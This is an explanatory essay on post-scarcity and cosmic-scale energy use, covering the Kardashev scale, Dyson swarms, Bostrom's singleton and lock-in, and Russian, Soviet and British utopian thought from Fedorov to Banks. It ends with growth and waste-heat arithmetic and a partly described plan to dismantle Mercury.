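# Post-scarcity futures and control of the cosmos: collective power, lock-in and whether it could be governed

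## What would post-scarcity and control of the stars mean?

Post-scarcity is a condition in which a society can meet everyone's material needs with little or no human labour. Writers on the far future often connect it with the idea that humanity might one day act as a whole and direct the matter and energy of planets, stars and eventually galaxies. The two ideas are related because a star's energy would be enough for almost any amount of production. But how much a society can produce is a separate question from who decides what to do with it.

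A society in the distant future could surround the Sun with solar collectors and catch most of its light. Half of the Sun's output is more than ten trillion times the power that humanity used in 2015. Machines could mine asteroids, grow food, build houses and repair one another without human help. After everyone was comfortable, nearly all of the energy would be left over. The society could use it to build habitats for a much larger population, run enormous computers or send ships to other stars, or it could leave most of the solar system alone for later generations. These uses compete, and if machines take a planet apart for raw material, the people who wanted to keep it lose it for good. So even a society this rich would need some way of deciding, and its members may well disagree about who should take part.

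### What "post-scarcity" covers

People often conflate three claims when they talk about post-scarcity: that everyone's basic needs are secure, that nobody has to work, and that nothing is scarce any more. Some of these require much more than others.

Securing basic needs is the most modest of these aims, and it may depend more on institutions than on machines. *Anarchist Automation* (2026), a proposal for running automated production as a commons, cites figures showing that roughly 735 million people still face chronic hunger, and argues that the main obstacle to wider access to basic goods is now plausibly institutional. Aaron Benanav, a researcher on automation and work, goes further in PopMatters' *Necessity and Freedom*, an excerpt from his 2020 book *Automation and the Future of Work*. He describes a tradition, running from Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) through Karl Marx to the anarchist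 Peter Kropotkin, whose members thought post-scarcity was possible without automating production. People would hold property in common, share the necessary work and keep the rest of their time for themselves. The American thinker W.E.B. Du Bois estimated that three to six hours of necessary labour per person would be enough. Everyone in such a society has what they need but still works, so Benanav uses "post-scarcity" more broadly than writers who reserve the term for automated societies.

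Freedom from work is distinct from freedom from need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "post-scarcity" for a world in which technology does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. In a review of Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) lists "post-work" and "post-scarcity" separately and adds a more extreme condition, the "post-instrumental" society, where machines could do almost anything better than a person could, including improving that person. A machine that replaces a worker does not by itself feed the worker, and *Anarchist Automation* warns that owners who no longer need wage labour may also lose much of their reason to provide for the population. People might also keep working in a world that could manage without their work. Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*,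 argue that as long as people care about social status, better technology need not reduce the demand for human labour.

The claim that nothing is scarce is much stronger, and very few serious writers defend it. Economists call something scarce when there is too little of it for every use people would like to make of it, so even something that exists in vast amounts can be scarce. *AI and the Economy* (2026) includes a forecast that artificial intelligence will make design, analysis and prediction very cheap while land, energy, physical resources and human time stay limited. A star's worth of power would greatly loosen the limit on energy without removing it. Some wants also concern rank, and no amount of production can satisfy those for everybody. In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in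 the world. He accepts that some people in a highly automated world would have unlimited appetites, but argues that they could not satisfy them by getting a job, because nobody would need their labour.

### Energy, machines and reach

The usual measure of a civilisation's physical power is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank possible civilisations by the energy they use. He defined Type I as a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" (quoted in Ćirković 2016), Type II as command of a star's whole output, and Type III as command of energy on the scale of a galaxy. Later versions usually follow the astronomer Carl Sagan, who set Type I at 10¹⁶ watts and made each later type ten billion times more powerful than the one before (Wright 2020, *Dyson Spheres*). Humanity has yet to reach Type I under Sagan's definition,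 although Kardashev had based that level on the technology of the 1960s.

| Type | Scale | Kardashev's figure (1964) | Figure after Sagan | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Planet | 4 × 10¹² W | 10¹⁶ W | Sunlight reaching the Earth: 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W |
| II | Star | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 10²⁶ W | Output of the Sun: 3.8 × 10²⁶ W |
| III | Galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 10³⁶ W | Starlight of the Milky Way: about 10³⁷ W |

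Sagan's spacing also allows fractional types. If P is a civilisation's power use in watts, its type is K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10. Humanity used about 1.7 × 10¹³ watts in 2015, which gives K ≈ 0.72. Because the scale is logarithmic, reaching Type I would take a nearly six-hundredfold increase. The scale measures only power use, so a Type II civilisation could be a democracy or a dictatorship, and some of its members could be hungry.

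To reach Type II, a civilisation would need something like a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), suggested that a growing technological species might come to live in an artificial habitat surrounding its star, and that astronomers could look for the waste heat. He was writing about extraterrestrials and said he was not predicting that humans would do the same. Many readers pictured a solid shell, which Dyson soon ruled out as mechanically impossible. One difficulty, Wright explains, is that a star exerts no net gravitational pull on a uniform shell around it, so without constant correction the shell could drift into the star. Separate collectors on their own orbits avoid this problem. A civilisation could also build them a few at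 a time and use the power from the early ones to make the rest, as *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes.

The design of a swarm doesn't determine who would control it. The collectors work independently, so they could have one owner or millions. A swarm might also be more than a power station. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, mentions speculation about using such structures for directed-energy weapons.

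Moving from one star to many would probably require self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find at their destination. The senders would build only the first few, and asteroids and starlight elsewhere would provide the material and energy for the rest. If every probe makes two copies and each copy travels on to do the same, the fortieth generation contains about a trillion probes, more than there are stars in the Milky Way. This calculation leaves out losses and the shortage of fresh targets, but it shows why a small launch could have very large consequences. All the first probe's descendants could also inherit any instruction it carries, including a mistake.

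Most recent writers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do the work in a post-scarcity economy. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines AGI as AI able to perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system that met only the second definition could design a mine without being able to dig it, so an economy free of human labour would need AGI that meets the first, together with robots. Superintelligence, which goes beyond both, is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

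Technological maturity is the stage at which a civilisation has invented nearly every useful technology. It differs from AGI, which a civilisation could have with centuries of discovery still ahead, and from Type II status, which a mature civilisation could forgo by choosing not to enclose a star. Maturity matters politically because new inventions have often upset old arrangements, and a mature civilisation would have few inventions left to make.

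### What "collective" can mean

People who talk about humanity "collectively" taking charge of the solar system may mean shared ownership, shared decision-making, or a union of minds or purposes. Much of the disagreement about the idea comes from this ambiguity.

Ownership is the most familiar form of control. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes private property, where particular individuals hold the rights to a resource, from collective property, where the state holds them, and common property, where all members of a group have a share. Both alternatives to private property have existed in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* notes that some societies have lasted for millennia, and satisfied all their members, with nothing like private ownership of land.

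Collective control means that humanity as a whole, or a body acting for it, decides what happens to resources, instead of private owners or rival states. Such a body can act for humanity without being accountable to it. Common ownership does not guarantee collective control, since a state could hold every collector around the Sun in the people's name while a dozen officials decide where the power goes. Collective control is also possible without common ownership. For example, private firms could own the collectors while an elected world assembly taxes them, limits how many they build and puts certain planets off limits.

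The most radical meaning is the merging of minds or purposes. In a weak form, people remain separate but come to want the same things. In a strong form, technology joins their minds so closely that it no longer makes sense to count individuals. Many stages are possible in between. Merging can also occur without common ownership or a common government. People who share every goal may still own their homes privately, and a merged mind could be one property owner among many. Citizens who own everything in common and vote on its use may, in turn, still disagree about nearly everything.

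### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Whether a government qualifies therefore depends on who is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed nearby. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

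Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers cases as different as a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, and a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it can dominate the world. A singleton might even lack a government. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count the values and their followers together as an "agency" in a broad sense. A moral code could also create a singleton if it required its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it and could detect cheats, holdouts would gain by joining, and the code might spread to everyone.

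A singleton need not be a tyranny, because the definition concerns only where final authority lies, not how anyone uses it. Its members could pursue different goals and elect its policymakers, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. All these forms could solve coordination problems that rival powers cannot, such as stopping an arms race or a scramble in which competing colonists use up the resources of space because anyone who holds back loses out.

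This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it gives limited comfort about any actual singleton. Bostrom himself lists checks on bad government that a bad singleton would escape, because no independent societies would exist outside it. Today a badly run state may fall behind its competitors or be invaded, its people can leave, its neighbours' inventions reach it, and better societies elsewhere give reformers a model. A good singleton might preserve varied societies within itself to reduce the danger, but it would have to choose to do so. The power to prevent internal threats also creates a difficulty for a democratic singleton, which must be able to defeat a coup and still let voters remove the people in charge. Much depends on who decides whether a challenge to those in charge is a coup or a legitimate attempt to replace them.

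In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence was the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. That trend is real, but it comes from one planet, where distances are short, so it is weak evidence about settlements separated by light-years. He also thought that surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to build, and that cryptography would make some kinds harder. He added that a singleton might last for ever if it had good enough tools for suppressing internal challenges.

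### Plenty and permanence

That sort of permanence is an example of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the future. Abundance could make lock-in more tempting. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that making a political order last requires sacrifices, such as slower growth, and that people who are already extremely rich may accept them because they gain little from further wealth. A poor society that froze its institutions would be giving up food and medicine, but a society with the energy of a star might hardly notice the loss.

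There may also be little time to think this over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes material abundance arriving in the same few years as races to claim resources in space and other decisions that are hard to reverse. The collectors and machines that could give everyone a comfortable life could also give whoever directs them the means to prevent any later change. It is an open question whether a civilisation could use them to end want without losing the ability to change course.

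## Who imagined a united humanity remaking the cosmos, and what did they fear?

The hope that a united humanity might take control of the cosmos took shape in Russia in the late nineteenth century. Over the next hundred years it appeared in novels, Marxist philosophy and popular science. Many of the people who developed it were socialists, who expected class conflict to end first. They disagreed about who would make the decisions afterwards, and several calmly described how the project could go wrong.

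### A common task and a shortage on Mars

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, believed that humanity's single task was to overcome death. Young (2013), in *Russian Thought lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the utopia of the resurrected*, calls him the pinnacle of Russian utopian thinking. His disciples assembled *The Philosophy of the Common Task* from his papers and published two volumes, in 1906 and 1913 (*Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*). His plan started with controlling nature. He wanted people to stop fighting one another and use that energy against floods, droughts, earthquakes and hurricanes, according to the summary of an English selection of his work (Fedorov, 1990).

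They would then bring back the dead. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov relied on a distinction in Russian between *voskresenie*, a resurrection like Christ's, which no human could bring about, and *voskreshenie*, raising others from the dead, as Christ raised Lazarus. Fedorov took *voskreshenie* to be the work Christianity had given humanity, and he expected science to accomplish it. The reunited families would settle other planets, as Google Arts & Culture notes, and spread life around the universe.

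Nobody in this scheme chooses the goal. Fedorov thought it followed from kinship, since every living person is the child of all the dead. He feared discord, and the loneliness of people who had forgotten their ancestors. He promises that union "does not absorb but exalts each individual" (in a translation reproduced in *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*), but he offered much less to anyone who did not want to take part. The common task also gave women a smaller part than men. Penzin (2018), in *Contingency and Necessity in Evald Ilyenkov's Communist Cosmology*, reports that the Soviet writer Igor Zabelin condemned Fedorov as a misogynist because his formula has "sons" resurrecting "fathers" and leaves women out. Penzin adds that women do appear in the details, where they work in laboratories to revive the remains that men have gathered.

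Alexander Bogdanov built his novel *Red Star* (1908) around the problem that even a people who agreed on everything could run short of materials. Bogdanov was one of the original Bolsheviks, and Lenin later attacked him for trying to reconcile Marxism with the ideas of the physicist Ernst Mach (Adams, 1989). In the novel, a Russian revolutionary named Leonid travels to Mars, where classes disappeared generations ago and meetings are brief and usually unanimous. When a group of experts or the residents of a city decide on a project, the Institute of Statistics publishes the amount of labour it needs, and workers fly in, finish it and leave within days or weeks.

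The Martians live at peace with one another, but they keep running short of natural resources. Seventy years before Leonid's visit the coal ran out, and they felled a large part of their forests as a stopgap, which damaged the climate for decades. Then the iron ore ran out. Now the statisticians expect a food shortage within thirty years unless chemists learn to make protein from inorganic matter. Leonid asks why the Martians don't have fewer children. His guide, Enno, answers that this would mean surrendering to the elements, and that people would lose faith in their collective strength. The expected shortage is therefore partly a choice, because the Martians treat population growth as a matter of principle.

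Leonid hears what follows from that principle in a recording of a congress, after a librarian has given him only the final resolutions. The astronomer Sterni argues that Venus is too dangerous to settle and that Earth, with eight times the riches of Mars, is the only suitable target. Earth's people would never give up land peacefully. If the Martians took some by force, patriotism would unite the Earth against them, and the colony would have to live as an armed camp. Fear and revenge would corrupt the colonists until they exterminated the natives anyway, so Sterni concludes that it would be more rational to exterminate them at the start. Writing nine years before the Russian Revolution, Bogdanov also has Sterni reject helping Earth's socialists to power. Sterni argues that the ruling classes would get any new technology first. If only a few countries became socialist, enemies would surround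 them, and years of terror and militarism would distort their socialism.

Netti, a doctor who loves Leonid, disputes the premise that Earth's people are a lower version of the Martians. If they were, she concedes, one might be able to agree with Sterni. But they are different, with their own history, languages and philosophy, and the universe could never replace them. The congress leans towards Venus. According to HiLobrow's *Best 1908 Adventures (7)* (2018), Leonid kills one of the Martians who threaten Earth and goes home to rejoin the revolution. Bogdanov saw, as Fedorov had not, that a people can share everything and consult all its members, yet still hold a reasoned debate about killing outsiders who have no vote.

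Leon Trotsky was more optimistic, and the projects he described were on Earth. In the last chapter of *Literature and Revolution* (1923), he imagines people under socialism dividing into "parties" over a giant canal, the distribution of oases in the Sahara or the control of the weather. He was answering the worry that too much solidarity would turn people into a passive herd. He thought people would still compete, but over projects and tastes, because everyone would be equally interested in the success of the whole. By the end of the chapter, people are moving mountains and rivers and redesigning their own bodies.

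Trotsky's parties are an attractive picture of collective control because they allow for disagreement among people who already have enough. But he assumed that political struggle would vanish along with classes, and even in a classless society a canal can ruin the valley where some people live. No such parties existed to debate the later Soviet projects to transform nature. In the same chapter, Trotsky accepted that the censor would "with propriety" suppress a comedy that wanted the old order back, though only during the revolutionary period. He did not explain who would decide when that period had ended.

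### Bernal's globes

The British scientist J. D. Bernal extended the idea beyond the Earth in far more detail in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). Bernal, a Marxist and a pioneer in using X-rays to study the structure of matter, began with materials. He predicted that chemists would soon design substances molecule by molecule instead of modifying stone, metal and wood. Light, elastic fabrics would replace heavy metal construction, and factories would make food with any flavour or texture. The population would grow, and people would be secure from want and have plenty of leisure. Bernal regarded this as an early stage because people would still depend on one planet, which receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy.

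They would move into space to use more of that energy. Bernal described a hollow globe about ten miles across that would orbit the Sun and house twenty or thirty thousand people. The builders would attach a ship to an asteroid, hollow out the asteroid and use the removed material for the first shell. A thin transparent skin would let in sunlight and repair itself when small meteors struck. Under it, a network carrying a chlorophyll-like fluid, or some electrical equivalent, would capture the light. Stores of solid oxygen, ice and carbon would lie below that, then machinery to recycle all waste. The inhabitants would live weightless in the open centre and move around using short wings. Bernal calculated that an interior eight miles across would offer as much room as a countryside 150 miles square, if each layer of living space were fifty feet deep.

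The globes would also reproduce, much as a single-celled organism divides. A colony would build a new globe against the outside of its own and release it once the new globe could support itself. This resembles the modern idea of a self-replicating probe, except that Bernal's globes carry their builders.

Bernal spent only one sentence on how a globe would be governed, saying it would need no more government than a modern hotel, apart from a few safety rules. That may be plausible inside a globe whose residents can leave whenever they like, but it doesn't address relations between globes, which Bernal expected to compete more and more for sunlight and for the asteroids they needed to grow. He named no authority that could divide these resources. In his account, the pressure drives some adventurous colony out of the solar system, and the competition can then begin again elsewhere.

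Bernal thought people would eventually stop living off the stars and start to reorganise them. He described a star as a huge store of energy that drains away as fast as its size allows. If people still needed energy, they would turn the stars into "efficient heat engines". He accepted that the universe might run down in the end, but thought intelligent organisation could make it last many millions of millions of times longer.

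The people doing this might no longer be recognisable. Bernal expected them to replace most of their bodies with machinery and to connect their minds so closely that the boundaries of the self would weaken. He could not decide whether these compound minds would keep merging until only one remained. The distances of space seemed to him to favour several, which would develop differently and come into conflict. In his view, then, even the merging of minds did not guarantee that anyone would speak for the whole.

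### Government by scientists

Bernal named the part of his book about human psychology after the devil, because he thought the main obstacles to this future were inside people. Better psychology might leave everyone so content with food, friendship, love and dancing that they lost interest in going further. People might come to hate machines and turn on them after some crisis. Humanity might also split in two, a possibility Bernal called the most unexpected but not necessarily the least probable.

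Bernal thought the split would begin as society's machinery grew more complicated and governments relied more on scientific experts. The experts would probably never hold any formal power. But as psychology improved, governing would depend less on force and more on advice, until real sovereignty lay with advisory bodies. Most people would be healthy, prosperous and free to enjoy the arts, and would gladly let others run things. Their rulers would know how to steer them into harmless occupations and keep them in "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". Bernal did not present this as a nightmare. He wrote that something like his whole scheme had about an even chance of happening.

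Bernal thought that not just any ruling group could do the same. If the politicians of his day tried it, they would grow less efficient while the clever people they excluded grew more effective, and a revolution would follow. He thought a government of scientists would be safer, but it could last only by "perpetually increasing its power" over both inanimate nature and what he called the "living environment". If it stopped, it would sink into pedantry and become an ordinary aristocracy.

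The condition makes sense given Bernal's account of why aristocracies fall. Earlier ruling classes differed from everyone else only superficially and did not keep widening the gap, so the rest of society could copy them and catch up. Scientists who stopped discovering things would be in the same position. To stay ahead, they would have to keep doing what nobody else could, and Bernal suggested they might do this by colonising the universe and mechanising the human body.

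If he was right, a society could have a political reason to keep taking apart asteroids and stars long after everyone had enough, because its government would depend on the expansion. The "living environment" also includes other people. But the argument is weaker than it sounds, because some aristocracies lasted for centuries with little technical progress. Rulers who could produce perfect docility also might not need to stay ahead of anyone, since no one would be trying to catch up.

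Bernal raised objections of his own. Science depends on the labour and money of outsiders, and it has to recruit talent from the whole population, which stops scientists from becoming a closed caste. Scientists are also emotionally conservative and loyal to humanity, so the idea of abandoning it would shock them. But he expected the practical obstacles to weaken. Scientific corporations would eventually control large funds and run their biggest experiments without asking anyone. He thought a capitalist state would probably not let them grow so powerful, but that in a future Soviet state scientific institutions would "gradually become the government". Education would teach everyone else to value science above morals or politics, making them less likely to resist.

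Bernal imagined that the scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, would eventually alter their bodies and leave Earth. By the time the others noticed that something terrible had happened, it would be too late to act. He mentioned that the new species might have to reduce the numbers of the old one in self-defence, but thought space offered a more convenient solution. The old humanity could keep Earth as a "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would not know they were being observed and experimented on. C. S. Lewis later attacked this way of thinking about power over nature.

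Bernal thought his solution should please both sides but felt that it somehow failed. He explained that people do not really want a probable future and instead hope some superhuman event will save them. A simpler explanation is that the people in the zoo never agreed to it and cannot leave. He was more candid about physical danger, writing that the risks would not shrink as people grew wiser, because they would know more, want more and dare more.

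### Conquering worlds and living stars

Olaf Stapledon, a British philosopher and novelist, asked what happens when many separate societies reach the stars, a question Bernal had left open. The narrator of his novel *Star Maker* (1937) travels in spirit through the history of the galaxy. Many worlds overcome class and national wars, unite, and reach something like utopia before they meet one another. Some of these united worlds become convinced that they have a mission to spread their way of life, and they build empires of conquered planets. Their conquests have little to do with hunger. Their internal harmony makes them more dangerous, because a whole planet can join a crusade with almost no dissent.

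Some of the peaceful worlds let the invaders destroy them, judging that arming for a long war would ruin the life they wanted to defend. The empires fall only when an older civilisation of two closely partnered species uses telepathy to break their hold from within. The surviving worlds then form a community in which each keeps its own character while they increasingly share a single mind. They surround their suns with nets of light traps until the galaxy grows dim. Dyson later acknowledged this image as a source of his own idea.

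When the community of worlds begins to move stars out of their natural courses, some of them erupt and burn up their planets. The stars turn out to be alive and conscious, and they see the creatures on the planets as vermin. Peace comes only after the two kinds of mind learn to communicate. The members of the community were wise and generous and had consulted one another fully, but unlike Bogdanov's Martians, who knew whom they were thinking of killing, they did not know that the raw material of their project had interests. A real community could make the same mistake even if stars are not alive.

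### Ilyenkov's last act

The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov imagined a united humanity whose cosmic task included its own death. He wrote "Cosmology of the Spirit" in the 1950s and called it a phantasmagoria. He read it to friends in his apartment for decades, according to Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald*, but never published it. According to Vivaldi's *A Commentary on Evald Ilyenkov's Cosmology of the Spirit* (2017), it first appeared in a Soviet journal in 1988, nine years after his suicide, and in full in 1991.

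Ilyenkov's *Cosmology of the Spirit* (English translation, 2017) starts from an infinite universe. If matter is infinite in space and time, he argued, thinking beings always exist somewhere in it. He concluded that thought is what the philosopher Baruch Spinoza called an attribute, a property that a substance can never lack. He also held that thought is the highest form matter can take, because anything higher would be beyond the reach of thought, and accepting that such a thing exists would mean bringing back God under another name. If development has an upper limit, he reasoned, it must also have a lower one, and matter must move between the two in an endless cycle.

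Physics seemed to offer no way for a dying universe to renew itself. Stars radiate their heat into space and do not recover it, so the universe should end in a cold, uniform state known as heat death. If the past were infinite, this would already have happened, so some process must gather the scattered energy and reignite it, but nobody had found one. Ilyenkov proposed that the missing process was thought. At the height of its powers, a civilisation in a dying region of the universe would deliberately start a chain reaction that turned the cold matter around it into a glowing cloud, from which new stars and eventually new minds would form. The civilisation would knowingly die in the fire to repay its debt to the nature that had produced it.

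This does not work as physics. Ilyenkov had noticed that splitting a nucleus releases more energy than breaking up a molecule, and he inferred that breaking ever smaller structures would release energy without limit. But no piece of matter can release more energy than its mass contains. Cosmologists also now estimate that the Big Bang happened about 13.8 billion years ago, so the fact that stars still shine needs no special explanation.

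The essay is more interesting as an argument about politics. Ilyenkov says only briefly that a classless society would have to come first, because humanity could fulfil its "great sacrificial duty" only with the culture such a society would create. Penzin argues that capitalism, which subordinates everything to short-term profit, would hold back the growth of collective intelligence and could never motivate a sacrifice from which nobody gains. On this reading, communism is a stage the universe needs in order to continue, rather than the happy end of history. If humanity fails to reach it, thought turns out to have been an accident after all. Penzin admires the essay and compares it to the exercises in which the Stoics imagined cosmic catastrophes to strengthen their self-command, but he concedes that a decisive argument for the necessity of thought "remains to be discovered".

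In a remark that Penzin quotes, the art theorist Boris Groys first described the essay as a revival of Aztec religion, in which a god burns himself to renew the world. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Groys (2024) later objected that Ilyenkov wanted to show that the cycle of the universe is necessary, yet made it depend on a moral choice. People might prefer a slow death in the cold to an instant one in the fire, and the cycle could continue forever only if every civilisation in an infinite series chose the fire. Groys also connects the essay to the atomic bomb, which had recently given human beings a power of destruction that they used to ascribe to God. He says Ilyenkov treated that power as the highest achievement of thought.

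The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek agrees in The Philosophical Salon that the vision should be taken seriously, but as a symptom. Ilyenkov assumes that reality is a complete, self-regulating whole. Žižek argues that reality is inconsistent from the start and that human freedom already breaks the chain of natural causes, so nobody needs to destroy the universe to prove it. He sees in the essay a "fatal flaw" of Western Marxism, although Ilyenkov was a Soviet philosopher. *Evald Ilyenkov's Cosmological Reflections* (Voznyak and Lymonchenko, 2020) treats the essay as more of an emotional response.

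None of these readings discusses the universe's other inhabitants at length. By Ilyenkov's own premises, the universe always contains other thinking beings, and he could not say how far the fire would spread. A civilisation that sacrificed itself, sure that it was doing its duty, might also exterminate another.

### The Culture and luxury communism

Later writers mostly kept the abundance but dropped the sacred duty. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set many of his books in the Culture, a civilisation of humans and intelligent machines without money, laws or compulsory work. "A Few Notes on the Culture", his 1994 essay on its principles, mainly argues that old forms of power cannot last in space, because ships and habitats are self-sufficient and people who dislike their rulers can leave. Banks thought that life within each habitat would tend towards socialism, since everyone there depends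 on everyone else, while relations between habitats would tend towards anarchy. In the Culture, any citizen may call a vote, and everyone affected by the outcome, human or machine, may take part.

The Culture also chooses to leave most matter alone, though it has the power to use all of it, which is rare in this tradition. Most of its people live on Orbitals, enormous rotating rings with many times the surface area of the Earth. Banks calculated that one Earth-sized planet has enough mass to make about 1,500 Orbitals, but said the Culture would never take a planet apart to build them, because the loose debris of an ordinary solar system is enough.

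Superintelligent machines called Minds do the planning, and Banks trusted them to be benevolent. His citizens live much like Bernal's contented masses, except that they can vote, leave and find out what their governors are doing. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in "Why the Culture Wins" (2017), is less comfortable with how the Culture treats other societies. In the past, he argues, cultures competed partly by supporting institutions that worked, such as armies and economies. Once technology solves the problems those institutions dealt with, the cultures that spread are the ones best at spreading. As Heath reads it, the Culture uses kindness and intrigue to make less advanced societies resemble it, much as Stapledon's empires used force. He doubts that it has any deeper purpose than to reproduce itself.

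Aaron Bastani, a British journalist, brought the idea back to practical politics in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He argued that automation, solar power, asteroid mining, gene editing and lab-grown food were making labour, energy and raw materials steadily cheaper, and that a society could use them to provide luxury for everyone. He wanted elected governments to bring this about through free public services, worker-owned firms and control over finance, and he rejected Soviet-style central planning. He feared that private owners would keep the new abundance artificially scarce. Mining companies, for example, could claim the asteroids and restrict the supply of metals to protect their prices.

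Aaron Benanav disputes Bastani and other theorists in *Automation and the Future of Work*. He holds that a society can secure everyone's needs without full automation. He attributes the weak demand for workers in recent decades mainly to slow economic growth, caused by too much industrial capacity worldwide, and much less to rapid progress in machines. His evidence predates the AI systems of the last few years, so it is a poor guide to how much work machines will soon be able to do. His other objection does not depend on the pace of technology. He argues that people who wait for machines to make sharing painless put off the decisions about ownership and necessary work that would determine who benefits when the machines arrive.

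## How much matter and energy could a civilisation command, and how fast?

To match the Sun's output, humanity would have to double its present power use of about 2 × 10¹³ watts roughly 44 times. At 3 per cent growth a year, each doubling takes about 23 years, and reaching the Sun's output takes about a thousand. At 1 per cent, the rate Dyson assumed in 1960, it takes about three thousand years. If capacity doubled every year, it would take about 44 years.

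The growth rate depends mainly on whether people or machines do the building. An economy that relies on people cannot double every year for long, because new workers take years to grow up and learn their trades. Machines that make more machines avoid that delay and can keep doubling for as long as they have raw material, energy and some way to stay cool.

| Power level | Watts | Doublings from today | Years at 3% growth |
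|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, after Sagan | 10¹⁶ | 9 | 210 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 310 |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44 | 1,030 |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | about 10³⁷ | 79 | 1,850 |

No civilisation could keep to the last row of this schedule, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Once a civilisation has used up its own star, travel speed limits its growth. The volume of a settled region that spreads at a constant speed grows with the cube of time, which is far slower than steady doubling.

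Yearly doubling would also give little warning. After 34 of the 44 years, the collectors would be catching about a thousandth of the Sun's light, and in the last year their share would grow from half to all of it.

### Heat on a planet

On Earth, waste heat would limit growth in energy use long before energy ran out, because nearly all the power people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space as infrared. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a small fractional increase in heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of that fraction. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin, so extra heat equal to 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight would warm it by about 0.6 degrees, before any feedbacks from clouds or ice.

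Waste heat from present power use warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do. If power use grew by 3 per cent a year, this warming would reach 0.6 degrees in about 140 years. A Type I civilisation on Sagan's definition would warm its planet by about 5 degrees if none of its power came from sunlight already reaching the ground. Fusion and power beamed down from space would not help, because both add heat the planet would not otherwise receive.

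This limit applies to the total heat produced, whoever owns the power stations. Each producer's heat warms everyone, so a planet near the limit would need some way to cap the total or move its heaviest industry elsewhere.

### Computers in orbit

Several companies say they plan to move some industry off the planet, starting with data centres. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes the largest of these plans. In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced Terafab, a chip factory in Austin, Texas. They want it to produce a terawatt (10¹² watts) of AI computing capacity a year, about fifty times the world's output at the time, and they want to send about 80 per cent of that capacity to orbit. In June SpaceX presented AI1, a satellite that would carry about 120 kilowatts of computers at an altitude of 600 kilometres, with solar panels about 70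 metres across. SpaceX plans up to a million of these satellites and needs permission for them from the US Federal Communications Commission. Google has a similar scheme called Project Suncatcher, and Amazon and Blue Origin have disclosed plans too.

Under its roadmap, SpaceX would launch about a gigawatt of computing a year by the end of 2027 and a terawatt a year, a thousand times as much, within several years after that. These are ambitions, and no company has shown that it can achieve them. Ivliev lists chip supply, launch rates, permits, debris and cost among the obstacles that could prevent this expansion.

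Even a full fleet of a million AI1 satellites would run on only about 1.2 × 10¹¹ watts, which is 0.6 per cent of present human power use and less than a thousandth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. The company's longer-range vision comes closer to a Dyson swarm. Factories on the Moon would make solar panels and radiators, and an electromagnetic launcher would send satellites into deep space, adding 500 to 1,000 terawatts of capacity a year. The upper figure is fifty times humanity's present power use.

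Computers are not easy to cool in space, even though it is cold, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. They can cool only by radiating, as *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on the search for alien computers around black holes, points out. At room temperature a surface radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a 120-kilowatt satellite would need a two-sided radiator of at least 130 square metres, and more once it absorbed heat from the Sun and the Earth. Engineers can build a radiator that size, but the area has to grow in proportion to the power.

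### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) sets out the best-known plan for a full swarm, which is to dismantle Mercury. The planet is close to the Sun, is rich in metal and has weak gravity. Robots would build one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use the power to mine rock and launch it. Factories would turn the rock into thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines, and the engines would send power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

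They make five main assumptions. A third of the captured sunlight reaches Mercury as usable power. A tenth of that power lifts material, and the rest goes to refining and losses. Half of the planet is suitable for making collectors. Turning rock into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years. Machines do all the work.

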